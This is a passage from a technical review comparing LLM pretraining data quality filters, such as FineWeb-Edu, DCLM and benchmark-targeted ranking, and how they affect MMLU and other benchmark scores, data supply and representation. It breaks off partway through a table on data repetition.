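Li and colleagues used their fastText classifier to build DCLM-Baseline, a 3.8-trillion-token dataset that appeared in the same month as the FineWeb-Edu paper. Developers have since argued about the two datasets, and published comparisons of them conflict.

Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, tested both datasets as sources of web text for a small model. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of each dataset and of two mixtures of them.

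| Test | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-Baseline | 60% Edu, 40% DCLM | 40% Edu, 60% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 36.5 |
| ARC | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 | 39.0 |
| HellaSwag | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 | 39.9 |
| PIQA | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

FineWeb-Edu did better on the three tests that resemble school exams, and DCLM-Baseline did better on the three about common sense. Ben Allal and colleagues chose the mixture with 60% FineWeb-Edu. On MMLU and ARC it scored almost exactly the weighted average of the two pure datasets, so a developer should expect mixing to give a score between the two, with no extra gain. The mixture noticeably beat the average only on HellaSwag (62.2 against an expected 61.0). The other mixture scored below both pure datasets on ARC, OpenBookQA and PIQA. This is hard to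 explain except as noise, which suggests that differences of about a point in this table mean little.

A more practical reason to mix the datasets is that together they contain 5.1 trillion tokens, and a developer with a long training run needs all the good text available.

Li and colleagues got the opposite result. Their comparison produced the 13.5-point MMLU gap mentioned at the start, in which a 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.3% when trained on FineWeb-Edu and 50.8% when trained on DCLM-Baseline. FineWeb-Edu also trailed on CORE, by a smaller but still large margin (41.9 against 48.9).

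FineWeb-Edu leads DCLM-Baseline by 2 points in one study and trails it by 13.5 in the other. The models differ in size by a factor of four, and the two papers' MMLU scores can't be compared directly because they use different scoring formats. Besides using different classifiers, the teams that built the two datasets extracted and deduplicated their text differently. A single setting of DCLM's Bloom filter appears to have moved MMLU by 12 points, so neither study can show how much of the difference comes from the classifier.

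That requires running both classifiers on the same pool. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) did this in October, in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, while trying to extend the two English classifiers to over 100 languages. They had a language model translate about 5 million non-English pages into English and scored the translations with the original classifiers. They then trained a small neural network to predict those scores from embeddings of the untranslated pages. They used each adapted classifier to select the top 10% of pages in every language, and compared models trained on those pages on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU.

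| Filter | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 27.4% | 29.3% | 37.1% |
| Adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier | 29.9% | 29.9% | 38.4% |
| Adapted DCLM classifier | 28.5% | 30.3% | 38.2% |

The two filters' scores are close, and the lead changes with model size. Averages over all the tests are just as close. This is the fairest comparison of the two notions of quality so far, but it has weaknesses. The 3B and 8B models were trained on the filtered text only for their last 50 and 63 billion tokens, respectively. The 8B model had already been trained on 9.5 trillion tokens of other data, so a filter could make little difference. The adapted DCLM classifier also works on embeddings, so it may have lost information that the original got from exact words and word pairs.

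*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* also reports a small difference between filters, in an Arabic experiment. With one cleaned Arabic pool, average accuracy was 34.03% without a quality classifier, 34.29% with a fastText classifier and 34.70% with an educational one. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the educational classifier kept less text, 136.9 billion words against 170.6 billion.

Given these results, the choice between the two classifiers probably does not explain most of a 13.5-point gap. A developer choosing between them can reasonably decide by cost, how much text each leaves, and whether common sense or exam knowledge matters more for the model.

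### Using several filters together

The two filters select rather different pages, so combining them is attractive. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, a dataset from December 2024, uses an ensemble of three classifiers. Two follow the FineWeb-Edu recipe but were trained on ratings from different large models, one from Mixtral 8x22B and the other from Nemotron-4 340B. The third is the DCLM fastText classifier.

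The three classifiers' raw scores are not comparable, so NVIDIA's researchers rank all documents by each classifier and divide each ranking into 20 equal groups. A document then gets the highest of its three group numbers, so it reaches the top group if any one classifier places it there. The top group would contain 5% of documents if all three classifiers always agreed, and 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, if they were completely independent. The less the classifiers agree, the more good text the ensemble keeps, and Nemotron-CC was meant to provide enough text for very long training runs.

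Among 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, the one that used the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than the one that used DCLM-Baseline. The gain can't all be attributed to the ensemble, because that part also contains a lot of text that a language model rewrote or generated from web pages.

Other developers instead require a page to pass both filters. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on training small models with little data, starts from DCLM-Baseline and applies the FineWeb-Edu classifier to it. The threshold is 2.75 in the first stage of training and 3.2 in the second, both stricter than the raw score of about 2.5 that FineWeb-Edu requires. The resulting dataset is much smaller and more uniform, which suits a small model that won't be trained on trillions of tokens, but a developer with a large training budget would run out of text.

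### Newer filters, and which gains reach MMLU

Several papers from 2026 claim improvements over both classifiers. Their average scores usually do go up, but few of them say much about MMLU.

Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, use a large model's ratings directly instead of training a small model to imitate them. They compute an embedding of every page, group similar pages into clusters, and merge those into larger clusters until they have a tree. Starting at the top, they have Gemini 2.5 Flash rate up to 100 random pieces of text from a cluster. They keep the whole cluster if the average rating is high enough and discard it if the average is low enough. Otherwise they repeat the procedure for each smaller cluster inside it. They can therefore discard a cluster of millions of casino advertisements after only 100 ratings.

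They prove that this works if the tree divides the pages into reasonably pure clusters. If the method ends up with K clusters and takes n ratings for each, then with probability 1 − δ the true average quality of the discarded pages exceeds the chosen threshold by at most

√(ln(1.3K/δ) / n).

For 1,000 clusters, 100 ratings each and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the FineWeb-Edu prompt, they discarded clusters with an average rating below 0.1 and kept those above 0.2, so the guarantee is too loose to be very informative about the actual experiment. The method may also need a lot of compute. They report that the large model rated fewer than 10% of the texts, but in a dataset of nearly 6 billion documents, that could still mean hundreds of millions of ratings, whereas FineWeb-Edu needed 460,000.

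Training 4-billion-parameter models on the text selected from FineWeb raised the ARC score from 37.9% to 47.3%, though the ordinary FineWeb-Edu classifier did slightly better, at 48.5%. MMLU scores stayed close to chance, between 24.5% and 30.2% across all model sizes and datasets. For MMLU, the paper cites MMLU-CF, a different test written to avoid contamination. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call the comparison with FineWeb-Edu inconclusive because the two filters learned from different large models.

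Seo and colleagues replace perplexity with word counts, which take less compute. They calculate each token's frequency p(x) in the whole corpus, then compute the mean of log p(x) and the standard deviation of p(x) for each document. They discard documents in which either value is far from the median. Normal prose mixes very common words like "the" with rarer ones like "artery" in a fairly steady proportion. A page of blank lines or foreign characters has an extreme mean, and a bare list of nouns has an unusual standard deviation.

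This filtering took 15 minutes on a corpus of 6 billion tokens, against 216 GPU hours for a perplexity filter. Models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the resulting text scored 9.20 on average over 20 tests (0 is chance), compared with 8.22 for perplexity, 7.09 for a fastText classifier and 5.78 without a filter. Each filter kept half of the text, and the models trained on only 3 billion distinct tokens, in two passes. The comparison therefore tested how well the filters remove garbage, and fastText's lower score is weak evidence of how well it would pick the best 10% from text that is already clean.

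MMLU isn't among the 20 tests, but Seo and colleagues mixed MMLU-Pro questions into the corpus and checked how many each filter kept. At a setting that keeps 50% of random text, their filter kept 62.9% of the questions and the perplexity filter kept 29.2%. They take this as a sign that their filter preserves valuable text. It also means that their filter would keep leaked test questions more often than ordinary pages.

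The best recent evidence on MMLU comes from classifiers for other languages. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained classifiers on embeddings from many languages at once and then trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens of the text they selected. They also tried harder negative examples. Random web pages are mostly advertisements, menus and spam, which a classifier soon learns to reject. So they took the pages that a first classifier had placed between the 50th and the 75th percentile, which are usually fluent but contain little information, and trained a second classifier to reject those. These are the scores on MMLU in translation:

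| Language | No filter | Classifier for one language | Multilingual classifier | Multilingual, harder negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 28.3% | 29.5% | 29.3% | 30.1% |
| Spanish | 28.1% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
| Chinese | 27.7% | 29.4% | 29.9% | not tested |

Every filter improved on unfiltered text in every language, by 1 to 2.7 points. The differences between the filters are less certain. In French, changing only the random seed used to sample the classifier's examples moved the average over all tests by 0.8 points.

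A classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic also selected French text about as well as a French one did, and a model trained on the text it selected scored 29.4% on translated MMLU. Turki and colleagues suggest that quality looks similar in every language. They acknowledge that the classifiers may instead recognize the layout of their positive examples, such as Wikipedia formatting or the templates of instruction data.

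The positive examples also include two of the tests used to evaluate the models, INCLUDE and a translation of MMLU, so the filter learned to select text that resembles those tests. The French score on INCLUDE rose from 38.7% to 45.8%, a larger gain than on any other French test.

Filters trained without exam questions as positive examples also raise MMLU scores, so that objection is not a serious one. Sabolčec and colleagues compared this multilingual classifier with the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier, which had learned from Llama's ratings instead. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 29.5% on Global-MMLU with the multilingual classifier and 29.9% with the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier.

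## Why filtered text raises knowledge scores

Leaked questions aside, a filter may raise MMLU scores by leaving a larger share of text on the tested subjects, by selecting text that resembles exam questions, or by removing junk that would use up model capacity. These explanations overlap, but they predict different results on other tests, so experiments can partly separate them.

### More text on the tested subjects

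The simplest explanation is that filtered text contains more history and science and less celebrity gossip. FineWeb-Edu's shift towards education, history, culture and politics fits this explanation well. Penedo and colleagues also found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia and academic writing better than models trained on FineWeb. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of French and English models, cites an analysis by Wettig and colleagues that attributes much of FineWeb-Edu's success to its preference for science and technology, academic writing and knowledge articles.

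If this is right, a filter should raise scores on school and university subjects but not on other kinds of facts. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reports results that can test this. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens from the cleaned DataComp-LM pool, once without a quality filter and once on the 10% of tokens that the DCLM classifier scored highest.

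| Test | No quality filter | DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.6 | 63.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 47.7 | 50.7 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 43.8 | 43.4 |
| WebQuestions (questions typed into a search engine) | 25.6 | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 60.5 | 60.4 |

MMLU rose by 8.5 points while both tests of general trivia fell slightly. On a second pool, NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, the classifier also raised MMLU, from 60.8 to 67.3, and lowered TriviaQA, from 45.3 to 44.2. So the model learned more of what MMLU tests from the filtered text, but did not become more knowledgeable in general.

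That agrees with the topic explanation, because quiz questions are often about films, sport and music. But it doesn't prove it, because TriviaQA also requires the model to write the answer instead of choosing among four options, as it does in MMLU. Comparing MMLU scores by subject would be a better test. FineWeb-Edu contains a smaller share of text about law than FineWeb does, so if topics explain the gain, Professional Law should improve much less than a subject like high school history.

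### Junk takes up room in the model

A model can store only a limited number of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the limit by training models on biographies of invented people, each with random attributes such as a birth date, birth city, university and employer. Because they generated the facts at random, they could calculate how many bits of information a model stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and models trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1. At 2 bits per parameter, the 1.71-billion-parameter models that Penedo and colleagues used could hold about 3.4 billion bits, or 430 megabytes.

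They then added junk, which made up seven eighths of the training tokens. It consisted of biographies of so many other people that the model rarely trained on the same one twice. The useful biographies still appeared 100 times each, but the model stored only about a twentieth as much information from them. With 300 exposures, it stored a third as much as it had from 100 exposures without junk. Even 1,000 exposures did not quite make up the difference.

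In the experiment, adding junk made the model learn far less from the useful pages, even though they appeared as often as before. In a real training run with a fixed number of tokens, junk also takes the place of useful pages, so the model trains on them less often.

When Allen-Zhu and Li used a small set of repeated biographies as the junk, it did almost no harm. This fits the finding that leftover duplicates matter little in runs of moderate size. The damaging kind of junk is a constant supply of new details that never recur, such as the dishes and prices in restaurant reviews. When they put the same marker, such as the address wikipedia.org, in front of every useful biography, the loss at 100 exposures shrank from 20-fold to 2-fold, so the model can learn to ignore junk if something distinguishes it from useful text.

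Unlike random biographies, web pages share grammar, vocabulary and many facts, so the 20-fold loss is probably much larger than any loss in ordinary pretraining. But the effect seems to go in the same direction. Larger models have more capacity, and Mizrahi and colleagues found that they do best with less strict filtering.

Filtering may well free up capacity, but what the model then stores depends on the topics of the remaining pages. If the removed text were useless for everything, the freed capacity should help the model store all kinds of facts, including trivia, and the flat TriviaQA scores would be hard to explain. But some text that is useless for MMLU contains answers to TriviaQA questions, such as a page about a singer's early albums.

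### What a quality classifier selects

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested whether quality classifiers find more text like their positive examples, as developers usually say, and found that this description is partly wrong.

They trained classifiers with several sets of positive examples, including the OpenHermes and ELI5 mix from DataComp-LM, and used each classifier to filter a large web dataset more and more strictly. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on each filtered dataset, then measured its accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, and how well it predicted the text of the positive examples. If a filter works by finding pages like its positive examples, the two measures should improve together.

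Accuracy mostly rose as the filter became stricter, while the models got better at predicting the positive examples at first and then got worse. When the positive examples came from OpenOrca (machine-written answers to instructions) or KnowledgePile (web pages about specialist knowledge), models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted those examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did. Both measures kept improving only when the classifier's positive examples were ARC-Easy's own questions.

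The reason lies in what a classifier computes. Let p₊(x) be the probability of a page x among the positive examples and p₀(x) its probability in the pool. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives the page a score of

s(x) = p₊(x) / (p₊(x) + p₀(x)),

which depends only on the ratio p₊(x)/p₀(x). Suppose that news-style explanations make up 2% of the positive examples and 1% of the pool, while step-by-step solutions make up 0.1% of the positive examples and 0.001% of the pool. The explanations have a ratio of 2 and a score of 0.67. The solutions have a ratio of 100 and a score of 0.99, so a strict filter keeps them and discards the explanations, even though explanations are twenty times as common among the positive examples. The classifier prefers pages that are unusual for the web, and it rejects anything that looks typical of the web even if the positive examples contain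 plenty of it.

Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by sorting the documents of KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The top group was also the closest to ARC-Easy in an embedding space. Continuing to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top group alone improved its ARC-Easy score, but training on all of KnowledgePile did not.

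Another method, CRISP, samples web pages so that their mix matches the positive examples, which is what many people think a classifier does. With OpenOrca as the example of good text, models trained on the pages CRISP chose predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the classifier's choices, but had lower test accuracy.

Another experiment by Nait Saada and colleagues mostly compares a loose filter with a strict one. They took the top 20% of the web dataset as a new set of positive examples, large enough to train on directly, and used it to select the top 1%. The model trained on the top 20% scored 50.1%, and the one trained on the top 1% scored 53.8%. They present this as evidence that filtered web text can beat the high-quality text that guided the filter, but the evidence is less convincing than it looks because the guiding text was itself a fifth of a web crawl.

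One of the paper's own experiments casts doubt on its conclusion that filters work mainly by removing bad text. Nait Saada and colleagues call one dataset cleaner than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second better than a model trained on the second does. When they scrambled the words of some documents, models trained on less scrambled text were mostly better at predicting more scrambled text too. This pattern did not hold for text ranked by a quality classifier, though it should have if the low-ranked pages were simply noisy. The paper's title fits these results less well than Nait Saada and colleagues' own inference, which is that the classifier ranks pages by something closer to style or subject, and that filtering is best understood as a way to bring training text closer to the tests.

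Most of this evidence comes from very small models and one science test, and it has little direct bearing on MMLU. But it explains why a developer can't judge a filter by whether its output looks like the positive examples.

### Aiming a filter at the test

Li and colleagues picked their positive examples by trying out candidates and comparing test scores, so the tests shaped their filter indirectly. Mizrahi and colleagues cut out the detour and built a filter that looks for text resembling test questions. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking or BETR, has four steps:

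1. Compute embeddings of 10 million random documents, less than 0.1% of the pool, and of more than 14,000 example questions from ten tests, including MMLU. Nearly all of the questions come from the tests' training sets, which are separate from the questions used for scoring.
2. For each question, rank all 10 million documents by similarity to it. A document's score is the best rank it gets from any question.
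3. Train a fastText classifier to distinguish the top 10% of these documents from the rest.
4. Run the classifier on the whole pool and keep the best-scoring 10% of tokens.

Each page is scored by its best rank for any question, so a page about thyroid surgery needs to be close to only one. When Mizrahi and colleagues instead rewarded pages for being fairly close to many questions, the average score over the ten tests dropped from 62.2 to 58.2. To reach the top 10%, a page had to be among the 200 or so closest to some question. Even these pages usually had a similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 means an identical embedding, so they were mostly related to the questions rather than copies of them.

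Mizrahi and colleagues tried a simpler approach, training a classifier to distinguish test questions from random web pages. The classifier was right 99.5% of the time because test questions look nothing like web pages, but the text it selected was worse (59.7 against 62.3). BETR's classifier must distinguish some web pages from others, which is harder.

To compare datasets, they trained 53 models on each, more than 500 in total, with compute budgets spanning a factor of a thousand. They fitted curves that predict test scores from compute and used them to find the compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute it takes to reach the same score when training on the baseline data. Across the ten tests, BETR's multiplier was 2.1 relative to DCLM-Baseline (1.8 on one pool and 2.5 on the other) and 4.7 relative to unfiltered text.

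MMLU was the exception on the DataComp-LM pool, the only one of the ten tests on which BETR did not beat the DCLM classifier. These are the MMLU scores of 7-billion-parameter models after 1.4 trillion tokens:

| Filter | DataComp-LM pool | Nemotron-CC pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 60.8 |
| NVIDIA's classifier ensemble | not tested | 67.2 |
| DCLM classifier | 63.1 | 67.3 |
| BETR, aimed at the ten tests | 62.6 | 68.3 |
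| BETR, aimed at 39 other tests | 63.1 | 68.7 |

Including MMLU among the targets gave almost no improvement over the DCLM classifier, which used chat instructions and Reddit explanations. Targeting 39 tests that did not include MMLU worked just as well. Those tests come from the suite that Li and colleagues used, which also has many exam-style questions, so this result doesn't show that any broad target would work.

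When the filter targets a single test, the choice of test matters a great deal. Mizrahi and colleagues repeated the procedure with one test as the target each time and trained 7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens each. The rows below show the filter's target, and the columns show the resulting scores.

| Target | MMLU | TriviaQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 25.3 | 50.8 |
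| ARC-Easy | 48.1 | 25.7 | 58.4 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 15.6 | 61.5 |
| All ten tests | 48.9 | 40.4 | 59.9 |

MMLU scores range over 24 points here, although every model trained on the same amount of text from the same pool. The model trained on text from the filter aimed at HellaSwag had the best HellaSwag score of the five but a very low MMLU score, so how good a filter looks depends on the benchmark.

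It is also notable that pages similar to grade-school science questions did more for MMLU than pages similar to trivia questions did, although MMLU is mainly a test of facts. Another comparison points the same way. Mizrahi and colleagues aimed BETR at whole collections of text instead of tests, and averaged the scores over the ten tests:

| Target | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 56.0 |
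| Code from GitHub | 52.3 |
| Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 60.2 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 60.4 |
| The 39 other tests | 60.9 |

DeepMind Mathematics consists of computer-generated school exercises with answers, and it contains no medicine, law or history. Pages that resemble it still led to average scores 4.5 points higher than pages that resemble Wikipedia. Pages that pose a problem and work through it may help with tests in general, since subject coverage alone should have given the Wikipedia-like pages a clear lead. However, these averages include common-sense tests, so they are only indirect evidence about MMLU.

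Selecting text to suit one set of tests can lower scores on others. The model whose filter targeted the ten tests averaged 44.2 on the 39 others, compared with 46.3 for the model that used the DCLM classifier and 46.4 for the model whose filter targeted those 39. The last two models had almost the same profile of scores, yet their filters agreed on only 32% of the documents they ranked in the top 10%. This low overlap suggests that good web text is not a single set of pages that any sufficiently accurate classifier would find.

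### MMLU questions as positive examples

A filter can come even closer to the test by learning from MMLU questions themselves, as the classifiers of Turki and colleagues did. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi had done this earlier, in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025), with a filter that now covers 20 languages. For each language, they trained a small neural network on embeddings of up to 80,000 positive examples and an equal number of random web pages. The positive examples were a mix of MMLU questions, local exam questions, chat conversations, and instructions with answers.

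They checked the method on English by training 1-billion-parameter models on 119 billion tokens:

| Training text | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 30.3 | 59.3 | 76.2 | 38.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.6 | 59.6 | 75.1 | 41.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 34.7 | 57.0 | 74.1 | 37.7 |
| Filter with MMLU among its examples | 34.0 | 60.4 | 75.1 | 38.7 |

The filter trained on MMLU questions led to no higher MMLU scores than FineWeb-Edu's filter, which was trained on Llama's ratings. MMLU questions alone were not especially good training examples for a filter either. Messmer and colleagues ranked filters by their results on all tests in five languages (lower is better). Training on MMLU questions alone gave an average rank of 3.57, compared with 2.91 for a large collection of templated instructions, 2.52 for the full mix and 4.09 for no filter.

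Part of the MMLU gain may come from leaked questions. Messmer and colleagues removed every document that shared a long run of words with a test, 0.19% of the filtered text, and retrained. The filtered text's lead over FineWeb on MMLU shrank from 3.7 points to 1.7. On French text the lead hardly changed, going from 1.9 points to 1.6. The French questions are translations, which are much less likely to appear on ordinary websites, so this result suggests that filtering gives a modest gain even without leaks. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a difference of two points between runs of this size could easily be noise.

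### How much word counts explain

BETR and the multilingual filter measure resemblance with neural networks. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, used a far cruder measure and still explained a surprising amount. They count how often each word occurs in a training dataset and in a test, and ignore word order entirely. If Q(w) is the share of word w in the test and P(w) its share in the dataset, the mismatch between them is

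UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w),

where UCE stands for unigram cross-entropy. A word that makes up one in a million words of the dataset contributes about 20 bits, weighted by how common it is in the test. If the dataset uses the word four times as often, that falls to 18 bits. A dataset therefore gets a low UCE if it uses the test's words often. Nearly all words in the tests occur somewhere in every dataset, so the differences come from frequency and not from missing vocabulary.

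Kim and colleagues trained models with up to 3.36 billion parameters on C4, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, and some small ones on OpenWebText. On each of ten tests, including MMLU, scores were higher when the vocabulary of the training text matched the test's more closely. This match also accounted for results that a single quality scale can't explain. For example, the old, roughly filtered C4 had both the best match and the best scores on HellaSwag and PIQA.

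A correlation across three or four datasets proves little because the datasets differ in many other ways, so Kim and colleagues also varied the match within one dataset. They ranked DCLM-Baseline's documents by how much each one improved the match to seven tests of school science and common sense, kept between 20% and 100% of the documents, and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens of each selection. Accuracy on the seven tests rose at every step, almost linearly (correlation −0.997), by about 14 points for each bit that UCE fell. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. The pattern was weaker in FineWeb-Edu, at about 8 points per bit.

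Like a fastText classifier, UCE doesn't measure whether a page is correct. Yet in most of the comparisons, it raised scores on the targeted tests by more than BETR did with the same targets. Much of a filter's effect on a test score may therefore come simply from choosing pages that use the test's vocabulary more often. The higher scores could reflect knowledge of the subject or familiarity with exams, because UCE favors pages that teach either one. A page with the words "artery", "gland" and "calcium" probably teaches some medicine, while a page full of "which of the following" teaches how exam questions are worded.

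That controlled experiment did not include MMLU, but Kim and colleagues report MMLU scores for a 30-billion-parameter model that they trained further in two ways. Training on about 2 trillion tokens of their usual mixture raised the score from 71.2 to 75.6. Training instead on 200 billion tokens of a mixture whose web text had gone through the word-count filter raised it to 74.3, which is 70% of the gain with about a tenth of the tokens. They did not run a comparison with 200 billion tokens of unfiltered web text, so the first tenth of further training may bring most of the gain whatever the filter. They also acknowledge that leaked questions may contribute to MMLU scores, because FineWeb-Edu had both the highest score and the most matching questions.

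### What filtered models lose

The table from Messmer and colleagues shows the most familiar trade-off. FineWeb-Edu scored 4.4 points higher than FineWeb on MMLU, but 2.3 lower on HellaSwag and 2.1 lower on PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks. HellaSwag's texts come from WikiHow guides and video captions, and PIQA's questions cover things like how to get a stain out of a shirt. An educational filter is unlikely to keep many pages of that kind. This loss is avoidable, since HellaSwag rose from 60.5 to 63.1 and MMLU rose by 8 points when Mizrahi and colleagues aimed BETR at all ten tests. Developers can keep practical knowledge by including it in the target, though the lower scores on the 39 other tests suggest that the model then gets worse at other things.

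Penedo and colleagues found that training on FineWeb-Edu also made models worse at predicting informal text, while making them better at predicting Wikipedia and academic writing. No multiple-choice exam would reveal the weaker predictions of informal text, but they matter for a model that has to understand how people write to one another.

Godey and colleagues tried to avoid such specialization by filtering for good writing instead of educational value. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct label 500,000 French and English documents as low, medium or high quality based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. They then trained a small model on these labels to filter the web text for their Gaperon models, much as FineWeb-Edu was filtered by a small model trained on its own labels.

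To compare how well models write, Gaperon's developers cut off documents partway, had several models continue them, and asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to grade the results for grammar, coherence, realism, originality and style. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model clearly beat models of similar size on two French collections, and it did better than OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 on abstracts of recent research papers. But it scored only 52.0% on MMLU, compared with 62.8% for OLMo 2 7B and 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

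This comparison is too loose to show a direct trade-off between good prose and exam knowledge. Gaperon's training text also included FineWeb-Edu, and at least a quarter of the text was French. Godey and colleagues list several engineering choices that may have hurt the model, such as training entirely in 16-bit precision. Gaperon also scored lower than OLMo 2 on HellaSwag (72.7 against 81.7), where filtering for general writing should not have been a disadvantage. Godey and colleagues ran only one controlled comparison, with 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 50 billion tokens. Training on the top 10% of text by writing quality gave about the same average score as training on FineWeb-Edu across five tests, which did not include MMLU.

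The prose ratings also need some caution, because closely related Llama models selected the training text and rated the output. If Llama models rate certain styles of prose higher, the filter would have trained Gaperon to write in those styles. The ratings do show that a model can score ten points lower than another on MMLU and still write continuations that a capable judge model rates higher.

Filters also change who appears in the training text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, identified about 128,000 mentions of known people in each of five samples from Common Crawl and applied seven filters to them. Two of the filters were quality classifiers in the style of GPT-3's, and the others were word lists and classifiers meant to remove toxic text. The table gives the share of mentions that three of the filters removed. "Post-colonial" is the paper's term for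 people from formerly colonized countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, Wikipedia as positive examples | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, OpenWebText as positive examples | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| List of offensive words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |

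The quality classifiers removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. When OpenWebText was the example of good text, the share of mentions that refer to women rose from 21% to 25%. The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed far less text, but most of them disproportionately removed mentions of women, partly because they delete sentences about pornographic actors. A developer concerned about representation therefore has more reason to check the toxicity filter first, before the quality filter.

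Stranisci and Hardmeier did not test the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifiers, which may behave differently. They also found that a quality classifier cannot replace a toxicity filter, because the one trained on Wikipedia left in more than 90% of the sentences that the other filters flagged as harmful.

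## Deciding how much text to discard

A stricter filter leaves better text but less of it. The best retention rate (the share of the pool that a filter keeps) therefore depends on how much text the training run needs. Most of the experiments described so far used no more than a few hundred billion tokens, so even a strict filter left enough text. A much larger run exhausts the good text, and the developer has to accept worse pages, repeat the good ones or rewrite some of the rejected ones.

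### When the filtered text runs out

Li and colleagues started from 240 trillion tokens and ended with 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%. DeepMind researchers found in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that a given amount of compute produces the best model with about 20 training tokens per parameter. By this commonly used rule, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, more than five times what the filter left. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses the same example to argue that strict filtering conflicts with the growth of training runs. A need for 20 trillion tokens is realistic, since DeepSeek-V4's training corpus has 32 trillion.

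Loosening the quality filter helps less than the size of the pool suggests, because most of the 240 trillion tokens are in other languages or fail the heuristic filters. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues put the cleaned English text at 24 trillion tokens. To get 20 trillion from it, the developer would have to keep 83% of the text, so the quality classifier would remove very little. Much of the classifier's benefit, which was 8.5 MMLU points in their 7-billion-parameter models, could then be lost.

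### Repeating the text

The developer could instead train on the 3.8 trillion tokens five times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models on samples of C4 to measure how much repeating data hurts performance. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 178 billion different tokens once, and another was trained on 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's final loss was only 0.5% higher.

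They fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. Four epochs (full passes over the dataset) are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, ten are worth 7.8, and forty are worth 14.9. However often the developer repeats the text, it is never worth more than 16 times its size.

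In the example, 20 trillion tokens make 5.3 epochs, so R is 4.3 and D′ is 17.9 trillion. Repetition wastes only about a tenth of the compute, so it looks well worthwhile.

Many of the 3.8 trillion tokens are duplicates. Li and colleagues found that full deduplication would remove another 85% of their dataset. If only 0.57 trillion tokens are distinct and the copies are spread evenly, the same run amounts to 35 epochs, and its 20 trillion tokens are worth about 8 trillion fresh ones. This is much less encouraging, though the estimate is rough because some pages have thousands of copies and others have none.

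The formula also describes loss on C4 and doesn't cover the choice between repeating good text and reading worse text once. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) tested that choice by comparing DCLM-Baseline with a reproduction of RefinedWeb, the text from which DCLM-Baseline's classifier selects the top 10% of documents. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens in total, drawn from smaller and smaller samples of DCLM-Baseline.

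They also varied weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and makes it harder for a model to memorize individual documents. CORE is again the average over 22 tests.

| Epochs | CORE, default weight decay | CORE, doubled weight decay | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 58.3 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 58.6 |
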